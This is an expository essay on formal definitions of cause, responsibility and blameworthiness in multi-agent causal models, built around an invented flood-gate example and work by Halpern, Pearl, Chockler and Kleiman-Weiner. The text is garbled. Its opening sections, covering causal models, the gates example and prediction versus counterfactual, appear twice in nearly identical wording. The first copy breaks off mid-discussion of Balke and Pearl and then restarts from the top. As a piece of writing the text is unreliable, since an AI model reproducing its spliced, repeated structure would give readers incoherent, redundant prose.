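# Blame and intention in causal models of several agents

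## Causal models, their queries and the agents in them

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of its causes. It lets us compute what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside, and what would have happened if someone had done so. Judgments of blame depend on the same sort of computation, usually a rough one. For example, someone who blames a driver for a death has some view of what would have happened if the driver had braked.

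Philosophers and lawyers have mostly stated their views on blame and intention in words, but since 2004 computer scientists have also stated such views as formulas. That year, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined a degree of blame using a probability distribution over causal models. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) added definitions of blameworthiness and intention. These definitions start from one agent acting against a background. When several agents act, the background includes the other agents' choices, and much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to assume about those choices when imagining that the agent had acted otherwise.

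### Variables, equations and contexts

Most of this literature uses the notation of Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) defines a model with two kinds of variables, exogenous and endogenous. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, while each endogenous variable has a structural equation that gives its value as a function of the other variables. Halpern considers only acyclic models, in which the variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and solving the equations in order then gives the value of every endogenous variable. A causal setting is a model together with a context.

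An invented example will do for most of what follows. Ana and Ben each look after a flood gate above a valley, and each can open the gate or leave it shut. The valley floods unless both open. Let A = 1 if Ana opens and 0 if she does not, let B do the same for Ben, and let F = 1 if the valley floods. Two exogenous variables, U_A and U_B, stand for whatever habits, moods and information lead each keeper to act as they do. The equations are:

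- A = U_A
- B = U_B
- F = 1 − A × B

A flood lowers Ana's and Ben's utility by 10 each, and opening a gate lowers the opener's utility by 2. Ana believes that Ben will open his gate with probability 0.1, whatever she does. In fact, both leave their gates shut, so the context is U_A = 0, U_B = 0, and F = 1.

Ana's belief is a probability distribution over causal settings, with 0.9 on the settings where U_B = 0 and 0.1 on those where U_B = 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call such a distribution, combined with a utility function, an "epistemic state", and they use the probabilities the agent holds before acting.

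Unlike algebraic equations, these equations run in only one direction, with the right-hand side determining the left. This matters when somebody intervenes on a variable, which means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a gas grill is on high, the flame depends on the gas and the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. If somebody sets the flame to low by other means, such as kerosene and a match, "Flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays on high because it doesn't depend on the flame.

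An intervention that opens Ana's gate replaces A = U_A with A = 1 and leaves Ben's equation unchanged. Halpern writes [A ← 1](F = 1) for the claim that the valley would flood if A were 1. The claim is true in the actual context, because B = 0 and so F = 1 − 1 × 0 = 1.

An intervention has no effect on anything upstream, so one does not reason back from the changed act to what must have led to it. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, observe that people do sometimes backtrack like this when they judge causes, and they restate Halpern's definition of cause so that it also works with counterfactuals that allow backtracking. For questions of blame, the ban on backtracking seems mostly right. When we ask what would have happened if Ana had opened her gate, we assume that she, Ben and the rest of the valley were no more conscientious than they actually were.

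### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) follows Pearl in distinguishing three kinds of query, each of which requires more information from the model than the last. A prediction is the probability of something given an observation, and computing it requires only a joint probability distribution over the variables. Computing the effect of an intervention also requires the directions of the causal arrows. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened under an intervention, given what was actually observed, and computing it generally requires the model's equations and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

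Predictive and interventional queries can have different answers when two variables share a cause. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) mentions the "obesity paradox": patients with more body fat survive intensive care more often, though the evidence suggests that the fat does not cause their survival. In the gates example, suppose that a siren sounds with probability 0.1 and that both keepers open their gates exactly when they hear it. If we see Ana open her gate, we can infer that Ben has opened his too, so the predicted probability of a flood is 0. Opening Ana's gate ourselves, regardless of the siren, tells us nothing about Ben's gate, which stays closed with probability 0.9, so the probability of a flood is 0.9. Without the siren, U_A and U_B are independent and the two queries have the same answer.

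All three kinds of query fit one procedure, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Update the probabilities of the exogenous variables on the evidence.
2. Intervene, by replacing the equations of the variables in question.
3. Solve the changed equations with the updated probabilities and read off the answer.

Plecko and Bareinboim point out that a prediction is the special case without the second step, and an intervention is the special case without the first. A counterfactual generally needs both steps.

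When Ana chooses before anyone has acted, there is no evidence to update on. If she leaves her gate shut, F = 1 whatever Ben does, so the probability of a flood is 1. If she opens it, the valley floods exactly when Ben does not open his, which she believes has probability 0.9.

The next morning, someone who saw that Ben left his gate shut asks what would have happened if Ana had opened hers. Step one assigns all the probability to U_B = 0. Step two sets A = 1. Step three gives F = 1 − 1 × 0 = 1, so the counterfactual probability of a flood is 1.

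The two computations use the same gates and equations and differ only in the information about Ben. Beforehand, Ana has to average over the case in which Ben opens his gate and opening hers saves the valley, and the case in which he doesn't and her effort is wasted: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Seeing Ben's gate shut rules out the first case, so the counterfactual answer is 1. If someone had seen Ben open his gate, the answer would have been 0. The forward-looking 0.9 is therefore the average of the two possible backward-looking answers, weighted by how likely Ana thought each case was.

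Evidence changes the counterfactual probability only if it tells the observer something about Ben. Suppose the observer knows only that Ana's gate was shut and that the valley flooded. With her gate shut, the valley was going to flood whatever Ben did, so the observer learns nothing about Ben from the flood, and the counterfactual probability stays at 0.9.

Ana estimated at the time that opening would cut the chance of a flood by 0.1, but in fact it would have achieved nothing. The forward-looking figure of 0.1 can be used to fault her, and the backward-looking figure of zero to defend her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base blameworthiness on the forward-looking figure because, they argue, blame presupposes that the agent, before acting, thought the act had some chance of making a difference. The backward-looking figure is closer to what people mean when they ask who caused the flood.

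I think a short example in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) is enough to show why a counterfactual needs equations, even though frequencies are much easier to obtain.

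## Causal models, their queries and the agents in them

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value from the values of its causes. It lets us compute what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside, and what would have happened if someone had done so. Judgments of blame depend on the same kind of computation, usually a rough one. Someone who blames a driver for a death has some view of what would have happened if the driver had braked.

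Philosophers and lawyers have mostly stated such views in words, but since 2004 computer scientists have also stated them as formulas. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) used a probability distribution over causal models to define a degree of blame. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) then defined blameworthiness and intention. These definitions start from one agent who acts against a background. When several agents act, the background includes other people's choices, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what to assume about those choices when imagining that the agent had acted otherwise.

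### Variables, equations and contexts

Most of this literature uses the notation of Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) describes models with two kinds of variables. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables, while structural equations determine the endogenous ones. Each endogenous variable has one equation, which gives its value as a function of the other variables. Halpern considers only acyclic models, whose variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and solving the equations in order then gives the value of every endogenous variable. A causal setting is a model together with a context.

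An invented example will do for most of what follows. Ana and Ben each look after a flood gate above a valley, and each can open the gate or leave it shut. The valley floods unless both open. Let A = 1 if Ana opens and 0 if she does not, let B do the same for Ben, and let F = 1 if the valley floods. Two exogenous variables, U_A and U_B, stand for whatever habits, moods and information lead each keeper to act as they do. The equations are:

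- A = U_A
- B = U_B
- F = 1 − A × B

A flood lowers each agent's utility by 10, and opening a gate lowers the opener's utility by 2. Ana believes that Ben opens his gate with probability 0.1, whatever she does. In fact both leave their gates shut, so the context is U_A = 0 and U_B = 0, and F = 1.

Ana's belief is a probability distribution over causal settings, with 0.9 on the settings where U_B = 0 and 0.1 on those where U_B = 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call such a distribution, together with a utility function, an "epistemic state", and they take the probabilities to be those the agent holds before acting.

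Unlike ordinary algebraic equations, these equations run in one direction only, from the right-hand side to the left. This matters when somebody intervenes on a variable, which means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas is on high, the flame depends on the gas and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. If somebody sets the flame to low by some other means, say with kerosene and a match, "Flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays on high because it doesn't depend on the flame.

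An intervention that opens Ana's gate replaces A = U_A with A = 1 and leaves Ben's equation unchanged. Halpern writes [A ← 1](F = 1) for the claim that the valley would flood if somebody set A to 1. The claim is true in the actual context, because B = 0 and so F = 1 − 1 × 0 = 1.

An intervention has no effect on anything upstream, so we do not backtrack, that is, reason from the changed act to what must have led to it. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) observe that people do sometimes backtrack when they judge causes, and they restate Halpern's definition of cause so that it also works with counterfactuals that allow backtracking. For questions of blame, ruling out backtracking seems mostly right. When we ask what would have followed if Ana had opened her gate, we hold fixed how conscientious she, Ben and the rest of the valley are.

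### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) follows Pearl in separating three kinds of query, each of which requires more information from the model than the last. A prediction is the probability of an event given an observation, and computing it requires only a joint probability distribution over the variables. Computing the effect of an intervention also requires knowing the direction of the causal arrows. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened under an intervention, given what somebody actually observed, and computing it generally requires the model's equations and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

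Prediction and intervention can give different probabilities when two variables share a cause. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, mention the "obesity paradox": patients with more body fat survive intensive care more often, though the evidence suggests that the fat does not save them. The same difference can arise with the gates. Suppose a siren sounds with probability 0.1 and both keepers open their gates exactly when they hear it. An observer who sees Ana open her gate can infer that Ben has opened his too, so the predicted probability of a flood is 0. But opening Ana's gate regardless of the siren gives no information about Ben's, so the probability of a flood is then 0.9. Without the siren, U_A and U_B are independent and the two queries give the same probability.

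All three kinds of query fit one procedure, whose steps go by the names abduction, action and prediction:

1. Update the probabilities of the exogenous variables on the evidence.
2. Intervene, by replacing the equations of the variables in question.
3. Solve the changed equations with the updated probabilities and read off the answer.

A counterfactual query generally needs both an update and an intervention. Plecko and Bareinboim point out that leaving out the intervention gives a prediction, and leaving out the update gives an intervention query.

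Ana chooses before anyone has acted, so she has no evidence to update on. If she leaves her gate shut, F = 1 whatever Ben does, so the probability of a flood is 1. If she opens it, the valley floods exactly when Ben does not open his, which she believes has probability 0.9.

The next morning, somebody who saw that Ben left his gate shut asks what would have happened if Ana had opened hers. Updating on this observation puts all the probability on U_B = 0, and the intervention sets A = 1. Solving the model gives F = 1 − 1 × 0 = 1, so the counterfactual probability of a flood is 1.

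Both computations use the same gates and equations but different information about Ben. Beforehand, Ana has to average over the case in which Ben opens his gate and her opening saves the valley, and the case in which he doesn't and her opening makes no difference, which gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Seeing Ben's gate shut rules out the first case, so the counterfactual answer is 1. If someone had seen Ben open his gate, the answer would have been 0. The forward-looking 0.9 is the average of these two counterfactual answers, weighted by how likely Ana thought each was.

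Evidence changes the answer only if it gives the observer information about Ben. Suppose the observer knows only that Ana's gate was shut and that the valley flooded. With her gate shut, the valley would have flooded whatever Ben did, so the observer learns nothing about Ben from the flood, and the counterfactual probability stays at 0.9.

Someone who wants to fault Ana can point out that, given what she believed at the time, opening would have cut the chance of a flood by 0.1. Her defender can reply that opening would in fact have achieved nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base blameworthiness on the first, forward-looking figure, because they hold that blame presupposes that the agent, before acting, thought the act had some chance of making a difference. The second, backward-looking figure is closer to what people want to know when they ask who caused the flood.

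*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) uses an example to show why answering a counterfactual requires equations as well as frequencies. A man goes to 90% of the parties that a friend of his attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight both are absent. Whether he would have come if she had depends on why he sometimes breaks this pattern, and two different explanations produce the same frequencies. If he breaks it because of illness or deadlines, the probability that he would have come is 90%. If he breaks it only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the probability is 100%, because their joint absence proves that he is not angry tonight.

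The two frequencies put bounds on the probability that he would have come if she had. On any evening the man would either go whatever she did, stay away whatever she did, do as she does, or do the opposite. Let t be the probability that he would go regardless. Given the frequencies, the probability is also t that he would stay away regardless, 0.9 − t that he does as she does, and 0.1 − t that he does the opposite, so t is at most 0.1. Since both were absent, he is neither going regardless nor doing the opposite. The share of the remaining probability in which he would have come is (0.9 − t)/0.9, which is between 8/9 and 1. Narrowing this range requires knowing why he stays away when he does. In Balke and Pearl's treatment, that reason is an exogenous factor that keeps the same value in the actual and the imagined world.

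### Actual causes

Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes cancer", from claims about actual causes, such as "this man's smoking caused his cancer". The usual legal test for an actual cause is the "but for" test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. A standard case shows that this test is too strict.

Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, and his stone would have shattered the bottle had hers not done so. Let ST and BT record whether each of them throws, SH and BH whether each one's stone hits the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. The context fixes ST = 1 and BT = 1, and the other equations are:

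- SH = ST
- BH = BT × (1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

When Suzy and Billy both throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If ST is set to 0, SH becomes 0 and Billy's stone hits the intact bottle, so BH becomes 1 and BS is still 1. The bottle also breaks if only Suzy throws, so by the but-for test neither throw caused the bottle to break.

Halpern's repair is to let one hold some facts fixed while imagining the act away. In his 2015 version, a set of variables X having the values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a causal setting if three conditions hold:

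- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the setting.
- **AC2.** There are other endogenous variables W, with actual values w, and alternative values x′ for X, such that φ would be false if somebody set X to x′ while holding W at w.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X will do.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

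For Suzy, let W be BH, whose actual value is 0 because Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we hold BH at 0 and set ST to 0, nothing hits the bottle, so BS = 0. AC2 therefore holds, and Suzy's throw is a cause. The same test fails for Billy, because whether the bottle shatters would depend on his throw only if SH were set to 0, and its actual value is 1. Halpern and Pass sum up the idea as a but-for test conditional on something true.

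Halpern and Pearl's first version, from 2001, allowed W to be set to values it did not actually have, under some further constraints. Mark Hopkins and Pearl gave a counterexample in which a prisoner dies if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man fires, or if a third man shoots. The first man loads, the second does not fire, and the third shoots. The 2001 definition counts the loading as a cause of death, because it lets us suppose that the second man fired and the third did not. A 2005 revision dealt with this case but left others unresolved, and the 2015 version requires W to keep its actual values.

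A drawback of this is that Ana's shut gate is not by itself a cause of the flood, and neither is Ben's. Setting A to 1 leaves F at 1, even if B is held at its actual value of 0. Setting both A and B to 1 keeps the valley dry, so the cause is A = 0 together with B = 0, and each keeper's inaction is only what Halpern calls part of a cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions each would be a cause outright, because those definitions let us suppose that the other gate is open. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started alone. He suggests that parts of causes are often what people mean by "causes" in ordinary speech, which seems right for the gates. This still leaves open how large a part each keeper had, which the degree of responsibility measures.

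A more awkward problem is that the verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern adds three variables to the forest-fire model, for fire caused by lightning alone, by the match alone, or by both. If we hold "lightning alone" and "match alone" at their actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire in the model. The lightning is now a full cause, and so is the match. Halpern regards this as a virtue, because a modeller who adds such variables evidently cares about the mechanism, but a keeper on trial might object that the verdict depends on the modeller's choice.

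Omissions raise a further difficulty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, someone's flowers die while she is away. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but hardly anyone counts the Queen's inaction as a cause. One response is to add a standard of what is normal or expected, and Halpern has worked on such additions with Christopher Hitchcock. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) lists normality, responsibility and contrast between alternatives among the things that the Halpern–Pearl definition leaves out. Leaving a flood gate shut is also an omission, and presumably we ask about Ana and Ben, rather than everyone else in the valley, because minding the gates is their job.

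No definition of cause is generally accepted. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), Halpern and Pearl's account remains the most influential, but new proposals and counterexamples continue to appear, and some authors have given up on a single definition. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, so he aims only to show that his is useful. Blame can be defined without settling this dispute. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that their definitions of blameworthiness and intention would not change if another counterfactual definition of cause were used.

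### Strategies, equilibria and coalitions

In another version of the stone-throwing story, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Billy waits and throws only if Suzy does not, so the equation for his throw is BT = 1 − ST. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because if we hold BT at its actual value of 0 and remove her throw, the bottle survives. Unlike the equation for whether a stone hits a bottle, this one describes a plan, and Billy could have had a different plan. Game theory has terms for choices of this kind.

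A decision rule gives the probability of each available act, given what the agent observes before acting. In a job-market example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker knows whether he is hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system, which observes only his education, then offers him a job or rejects him. The worker's decision rule has one probability of going to university for each temperament, and the firm's has one probability of an offer for each level of education. An agent's strategy, which Hammond and colleagues call a policy, is the set of all its decision rules. Ana and Ben each make one decision and observe nothing beforehand, so each one's strategy is a single number, the probability of opening.

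A causal model of a game leaves the agents' decision variables without probabilities until the agents have chosen strategies, and adds variables for their payoffs. The payoffs at the gates are as follows, with Ana's first:

| | Ben opens | Ben leaves it shut |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana opens** | −2, −2 | −12, −10 |
| **Ana leaves it shut** | −10, −12 | −10, −10 |

A best response is a strategy that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given the strategies of the others. If Ben opens with probability p, Ana expects −10 from leaving her gate shut and −2 − 10(1 − p) from opening it. Opening is better only when p is above 0.2. Ana believes p is 0.1, so she expects −11 from opening, and her best response given that belief is to leave the gate shut. She may still be to blame, because her calculation leaves out everyone else in the valley.

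In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best response to all the others. The gate example has three equilibria. Both keepers leave their gates shut, both open them, or each opens with probability 0.2, which leaves the other indifferent between opening and not opening. Both gates in fact stayed shut, which matches the first equilibrium. The payoffs did not make that equilibrium inevitable, so a question about what Ben would have done if Ana had been known to follow a different strategy can have more than one answer.

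A coalition is a set of agents treated as able to change their acts or strategies together. Neither Ana nor Ben could have kept the valley dry alone once the other's gate was shut. As a coalition they could have, because setting A and B both to 1 gives F = 0, even after the update on everything that anyone saw. Each would have been better off by 8.

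## From responsibility to blameworthiness, 2004 to 2018

Ana and Ben each left a gate shut, but whether Ana's act was a cause of the flood is a yes-or-no question, and the answer doesn't settle how responsible she is. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposed measuring an agent's responsibility with a number that depends on how much else would have had to be different before the agent's own act decided the outcome.

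### Counting changes

Suppose eleven people vote and one candidate wins 6–5. Each of the six could have reversed the result by voting the other way. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have reversed it. But if five of the eleven had voted for the loser, the count would have been 6–5, and each of the other six could have reversed the result.

The degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must be changed to make the outcome depend on the act. An act that is not a cause has responsibility 0. Each of the six winning voters in the close election has responsibility 1, and each of the eleven in the landslide has 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter would have 1/501.

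The measure uses the 2001 definition of cause, which lets us suppose that other people acted differently. Under those changes, the act must still bring about the outcome even if we reset any of the variables between the act and the outcome to their actual values. Billy, whose stone arrived too late, therefore has responsibility 0. His throw becomes decisive if we suppose that Suzy did not throw. But his stone did not actually hit the bottle, and if we restore that fact, the bottle survives.

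Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on the model. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, her responsibility is 1/2, because her throw makes a difference only once Billy's is removed. If the model also includes whose stone hit, her responsibility is 1, because we can hold Billy's miss fixed without changing anything that actually happened. But holding it fixed while removing Suzy's throw means imagining that Billy's accurate throw misses an unbroken bottle. If the modeller rules this out as unreasonable, her responsibility is 1/2 again.

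In the gates example, the flood does not depend on Ana while Ben's gate is shut. One change, opening Ben's gate, would make the flood depend on her, so k = 1 and her responsibility is 1/2. Ben's responsibility is also 1/2. If Ben had opened his gate, Ana's responsibility would have been 1.

These numbers need not add up to 1. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election, and if it takes two stones to break a bottle, both throwers have responsibility 1. Courts don't follow the numbers closely either. If Suzy's and Billy's stones hit a $100 bottle at once and either would have broken it, each thrower has responsibility 1/2, which might suggest that each owes $50. Chockler and Halpern point out that the American doctrine of joint and several liability lets the owner recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay.

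*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. The measure is less convincing when agents contribute unequally. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both back the winner. The big voter has responsibility 1. The small voter still has responsibility 1/2, because his vote would decide the election if the big voter split his votes evenly.

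Chockler and Halpern suggest giving variables weights, so that responsibility becomes the weight of the act divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the changes needed. In their example, a porch collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say the porch can bear 999 pounds and give each person an unweighted responsibility of 1/2, but this seems to be a slip. That porch would have held if either load had been missing, so both people have responsibility 1, with or without weights. The example works if either load alone would have brought the porch down. Each person's responsibility is then 1/2 without weights, and 0.9 and 0.1 respectively with them.

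### Averaging over what the agent believed

Degree of responsibility takes all the relevant facts as known, but agents usually have to act without knowing them. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has a live bullet while the others have blanks. None of them knows who has the live bullet. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, even though all ten knew the same things and made the same choice.

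Expected responsibility averages the degree of responsibility over the agent's epistemic state, weighting each causal setting by its probability:

expected responsibility = Σ Pr(setting) × (degree of responsibility in that setting)

Chockler and Halpern call an agent's expected responsibility his "degree of blame". A marksman who thinks he is as likely as any other to have the bullet has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who has the bullet but is certain he doesn't has a responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

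In a longer example, Suzy considers four situations equally likely before she throws. If the bottle is already broken, her responsibility is 0. If Billy's stone hits at the same moment as hers, it is 1/2. In the other two situations, her stone hits first or Billy does not throw, and her responsibility is 1. Her expected responsibility is the average, 5/8.

Ana assigns probability 0.1 to Ben opening his gate, in which case leaving hers shut has responsibility 1. She assigns probability 0.9 to Ben leaving his gate shut, in which case her responsibility is 1/2. Her expected responsibility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55.

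By design, neither measure takes account of the agent's intentions or of what else the agent could have done. Chockler and Halpern give the example of President Truman, who was in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They say that whether his decision was reprehensible depends on his alternatives and their likely outcomes. The measures also leave out the effort or danger involved in acting. Ana's 0.55 would be the same whether she could open the gate with one finger or had to wade through the flood to reach the wheel.

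### The definition of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the difference an act makes to the probability of an outcome. Let a be the agent's act, a′ an alternative and φ the outcome. Then

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A ← a]φ) − Pr([A ← a′]φ))

where Pr is the probability distribution in the epistemic state. If the alternative would have made the outcome just as likely, or more so, δ is 0.

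Blame must depend on more than this difference in probability, as their example of Bob and Tom illustrates. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but he did nothing and Tom died. The probability of Tom's death differs by 1 between Bob's two choices, the largest difference possible, yet hardly anyone would blame Bob much.

The definition therefore includes the cost of acting. The modeller picks out some action-cost variables, which describe such things as the effort, danger or distress that an act involves. The cost c(a) is the expected drop in utility when we set these variables to the values that a would give them and leave the agent's act itself as it was:

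c(a) = Σ Pr(setting) × (utility in that setting − utility with the action-cost variables set as a would set them)

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the variables to be chosen so that setting them in this way never raises utility and leaving some of them out never makes an act look costlier.

The last ingredient is a number N, larger than the cost of any available act, which fixes how much costs matter. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ relative to a′ is

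db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The fraction is the mitigation factor, which equals 1 when the alternative costs no more than the act and falls as the alternative's extra cost rises. The overall degree of blameworthiness of a for φ is the maximum of db(a, a′, φ) over all alternatives a′.

Suppose that Bob would lose 100 units of utility by giving up his life and none by doing nothing. With N = 101, the mitigation factor is 1/101 and his blameworthiness is about 0.01, but with N = 1,000 his blameworthiness is 0.9. The definition does not determine which figure is right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. People who agree on every fact about Bob can still disagree about N, and most real disagreements about his conduct would probably be about N.

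According to Ana's beliefs, opening her gate would have cut the chance of a flood by 0.1, so δ is 0.1. If we ignore the effort of turning the wheel, her blameworthiness is also 0.1. To include that effort, we add an action-cost variable that gives opening the gate a cost of 2 and leaving it shut a cost of 0. With N = 10, the mitigation factor is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, and her blameworthiness is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

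Taking the maximum matters when there are more than two acts. Suppose Ana could also have cycled to Ben's gate and opened both, at a cost of 6. That would certainly have prevented the flood, so δ = 1, and the mitigation factor is 0.4. Her blameworthiness would then be 0.4, five times what it was before, although she did the same thing and held the same beliefs about Ben. People who disagree about blame may therefore be disagreeing about which acts were open to the agent.

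### Why Ana's two figures differ

Ana's expected responsibility is 0.55, and her blameworthiness is 0.1 if we ignore effort. Both are averages over two cases. When Ben opens his gate, Ana's act is decisive and counts as 1 in both measures. When Ben leaves his gate shut, Ana cannot prevent the flood, so blameworthiness counts this case as 0. Expected responsibility counts it as 1/2, because we may suppose that Ben had opened his gate. This case has probability 0.9, so the two measures differ by 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45.

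If p is the probability that Ben opens, expected responsibility is (1 + p)/2, blameworthiness without effort is p, and blameworthiness with effort is 0.8p:

| Ana's probability that Ben opens | Expected responsibility | Blameworthiness, effort ignored | Blameworthiness, effort counted, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

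In the top row, a keeper who feels sure that the other will do nothing has no blameworthiness, and if both feel sure, neither has any. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the same uncomfortable result for fishermen who each expect the rest to overfish. But expected responsibility is odd too, because it never falls below 1/2, however useless Ana's effort would have been.

### Which outcome, and whose probabilities

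Blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome, and an agent is blameworthy for it only if another act would have made that outcome less likely. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people die unless the agent pulls a lever. If he pulls it, five of them die anyway and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths, because he could not have prevented them. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, less any reduction for the cost of pulling.

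In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. Because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider outcomes one at a time, an agent who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the one death, even though most people think pulling it is permissible. Their measure of blameworthiness does not show whether the agent acted wrongly overall. They concede that other writers might use the word "responsible" for what they call "blameworthy".

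Choosing which probabilities to use is a harder problem. Someone who drinks several bottles of beer, drives off and runs over a pedestrian may sincerely have believed that an accident was unlikely. If he put the chance at 0.001 when driving and 0 when staying at home, δ computed from his beliefs is 0.001 and he is hardly to blame, which seems plainly wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow whatever distribution we think most appropriate, and here they would not use the driver's own. For a doctor who kills a patient because he was too lazy to read a warning about a drug, they would use the probabilities he would have had after reading it.

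Chockler and Halpern had already discussed a similar doctor. They distinguish what the agent believed before acting, what the agent should have believed, and what the agent believes afterwards. They cite the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, according to whom different legal theories have treated each of these as relevant.

The choice can change the figure a good deal. Suppose Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before Glenn falls ill, the probability that the spraying will give him a cold is 0.1, and at $300 a cold the expected damage is $30. If Glenn then catches a cold, the probability that the spraying caused it is 1/3, because the spraying accounted for 10 percentage points of his 30% chance. The expected damage is now $100.

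There is no formula for what somebody should have believed. This hardly matters for the drunk driver, because everyone knows that drinking makes driving dangerous, but it matters more for Ana. If Ben had told her that morning that he meant to open his gate and she wasn't listening, the right probability may be nearer 0.9 than 0.1, and a probability of 0.9 would raise her blameworthiness without effort to 0.9.

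### Praise, and the work of computing

Defining praiseworthiness takes more than replacing the bad outcome in the definition of blameworthiness with a good one. Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, so he made a difference of 1 to Tom's survival relative to shooting him, but it would be strange to praise him for that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with a default act, usually doing nothing. We praise people more for good acts that are dangerous or difficult, but not for effort beyond what an equally effective act would have required. Agents get no praise for outcomes they did not intend.

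Blameworthiness is fairly easy to compute. One solves the equations for every act in every causal setting that the agent considers possible, so the time needed grows polynomially with the number of acts and settings. But each further yes-or-no fact about which the agent is unsure can double the number of settings, so the computation may still take very long. Degree of responsibility is harder to compute because one must search through the sets of variables that might be changed. Chockler and Halpern prove that this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

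### Frankfurt's case

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be morally responsible for something even if he could not have done otherwise. In the version of his example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones poisons Smith's drink. If Jones doesn't, Black will hand him a gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink of his own accord, so Black does nothing, and Smith dies.

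Jones's poisoning of Smith is an actual cause of the death, because Smith would have lived if Jones had not used the poison and Black had still not intervened. Jones also intended the death, since, roughly speaking, he would not have used the poison if it had made no difference to whether Smith died.

Jones's blameworthiness depends on how likely it was that Black would succeed. Let q be the probability that Smith would have died anyway, through Black and the gun. The probability of death is 1 if Jones uses the poison and q if he doesn't, so δ = 1 − q. In many versions of the story Jones has never heard of Black, so given his own beliefs q is 0 and his blameworthiness is 1. If q is 0.9, his blameworthiness is 0.1. If the epistemic state makes Black's success certain, his blameworthiness is 0, even though he intended to kill Smith and did.

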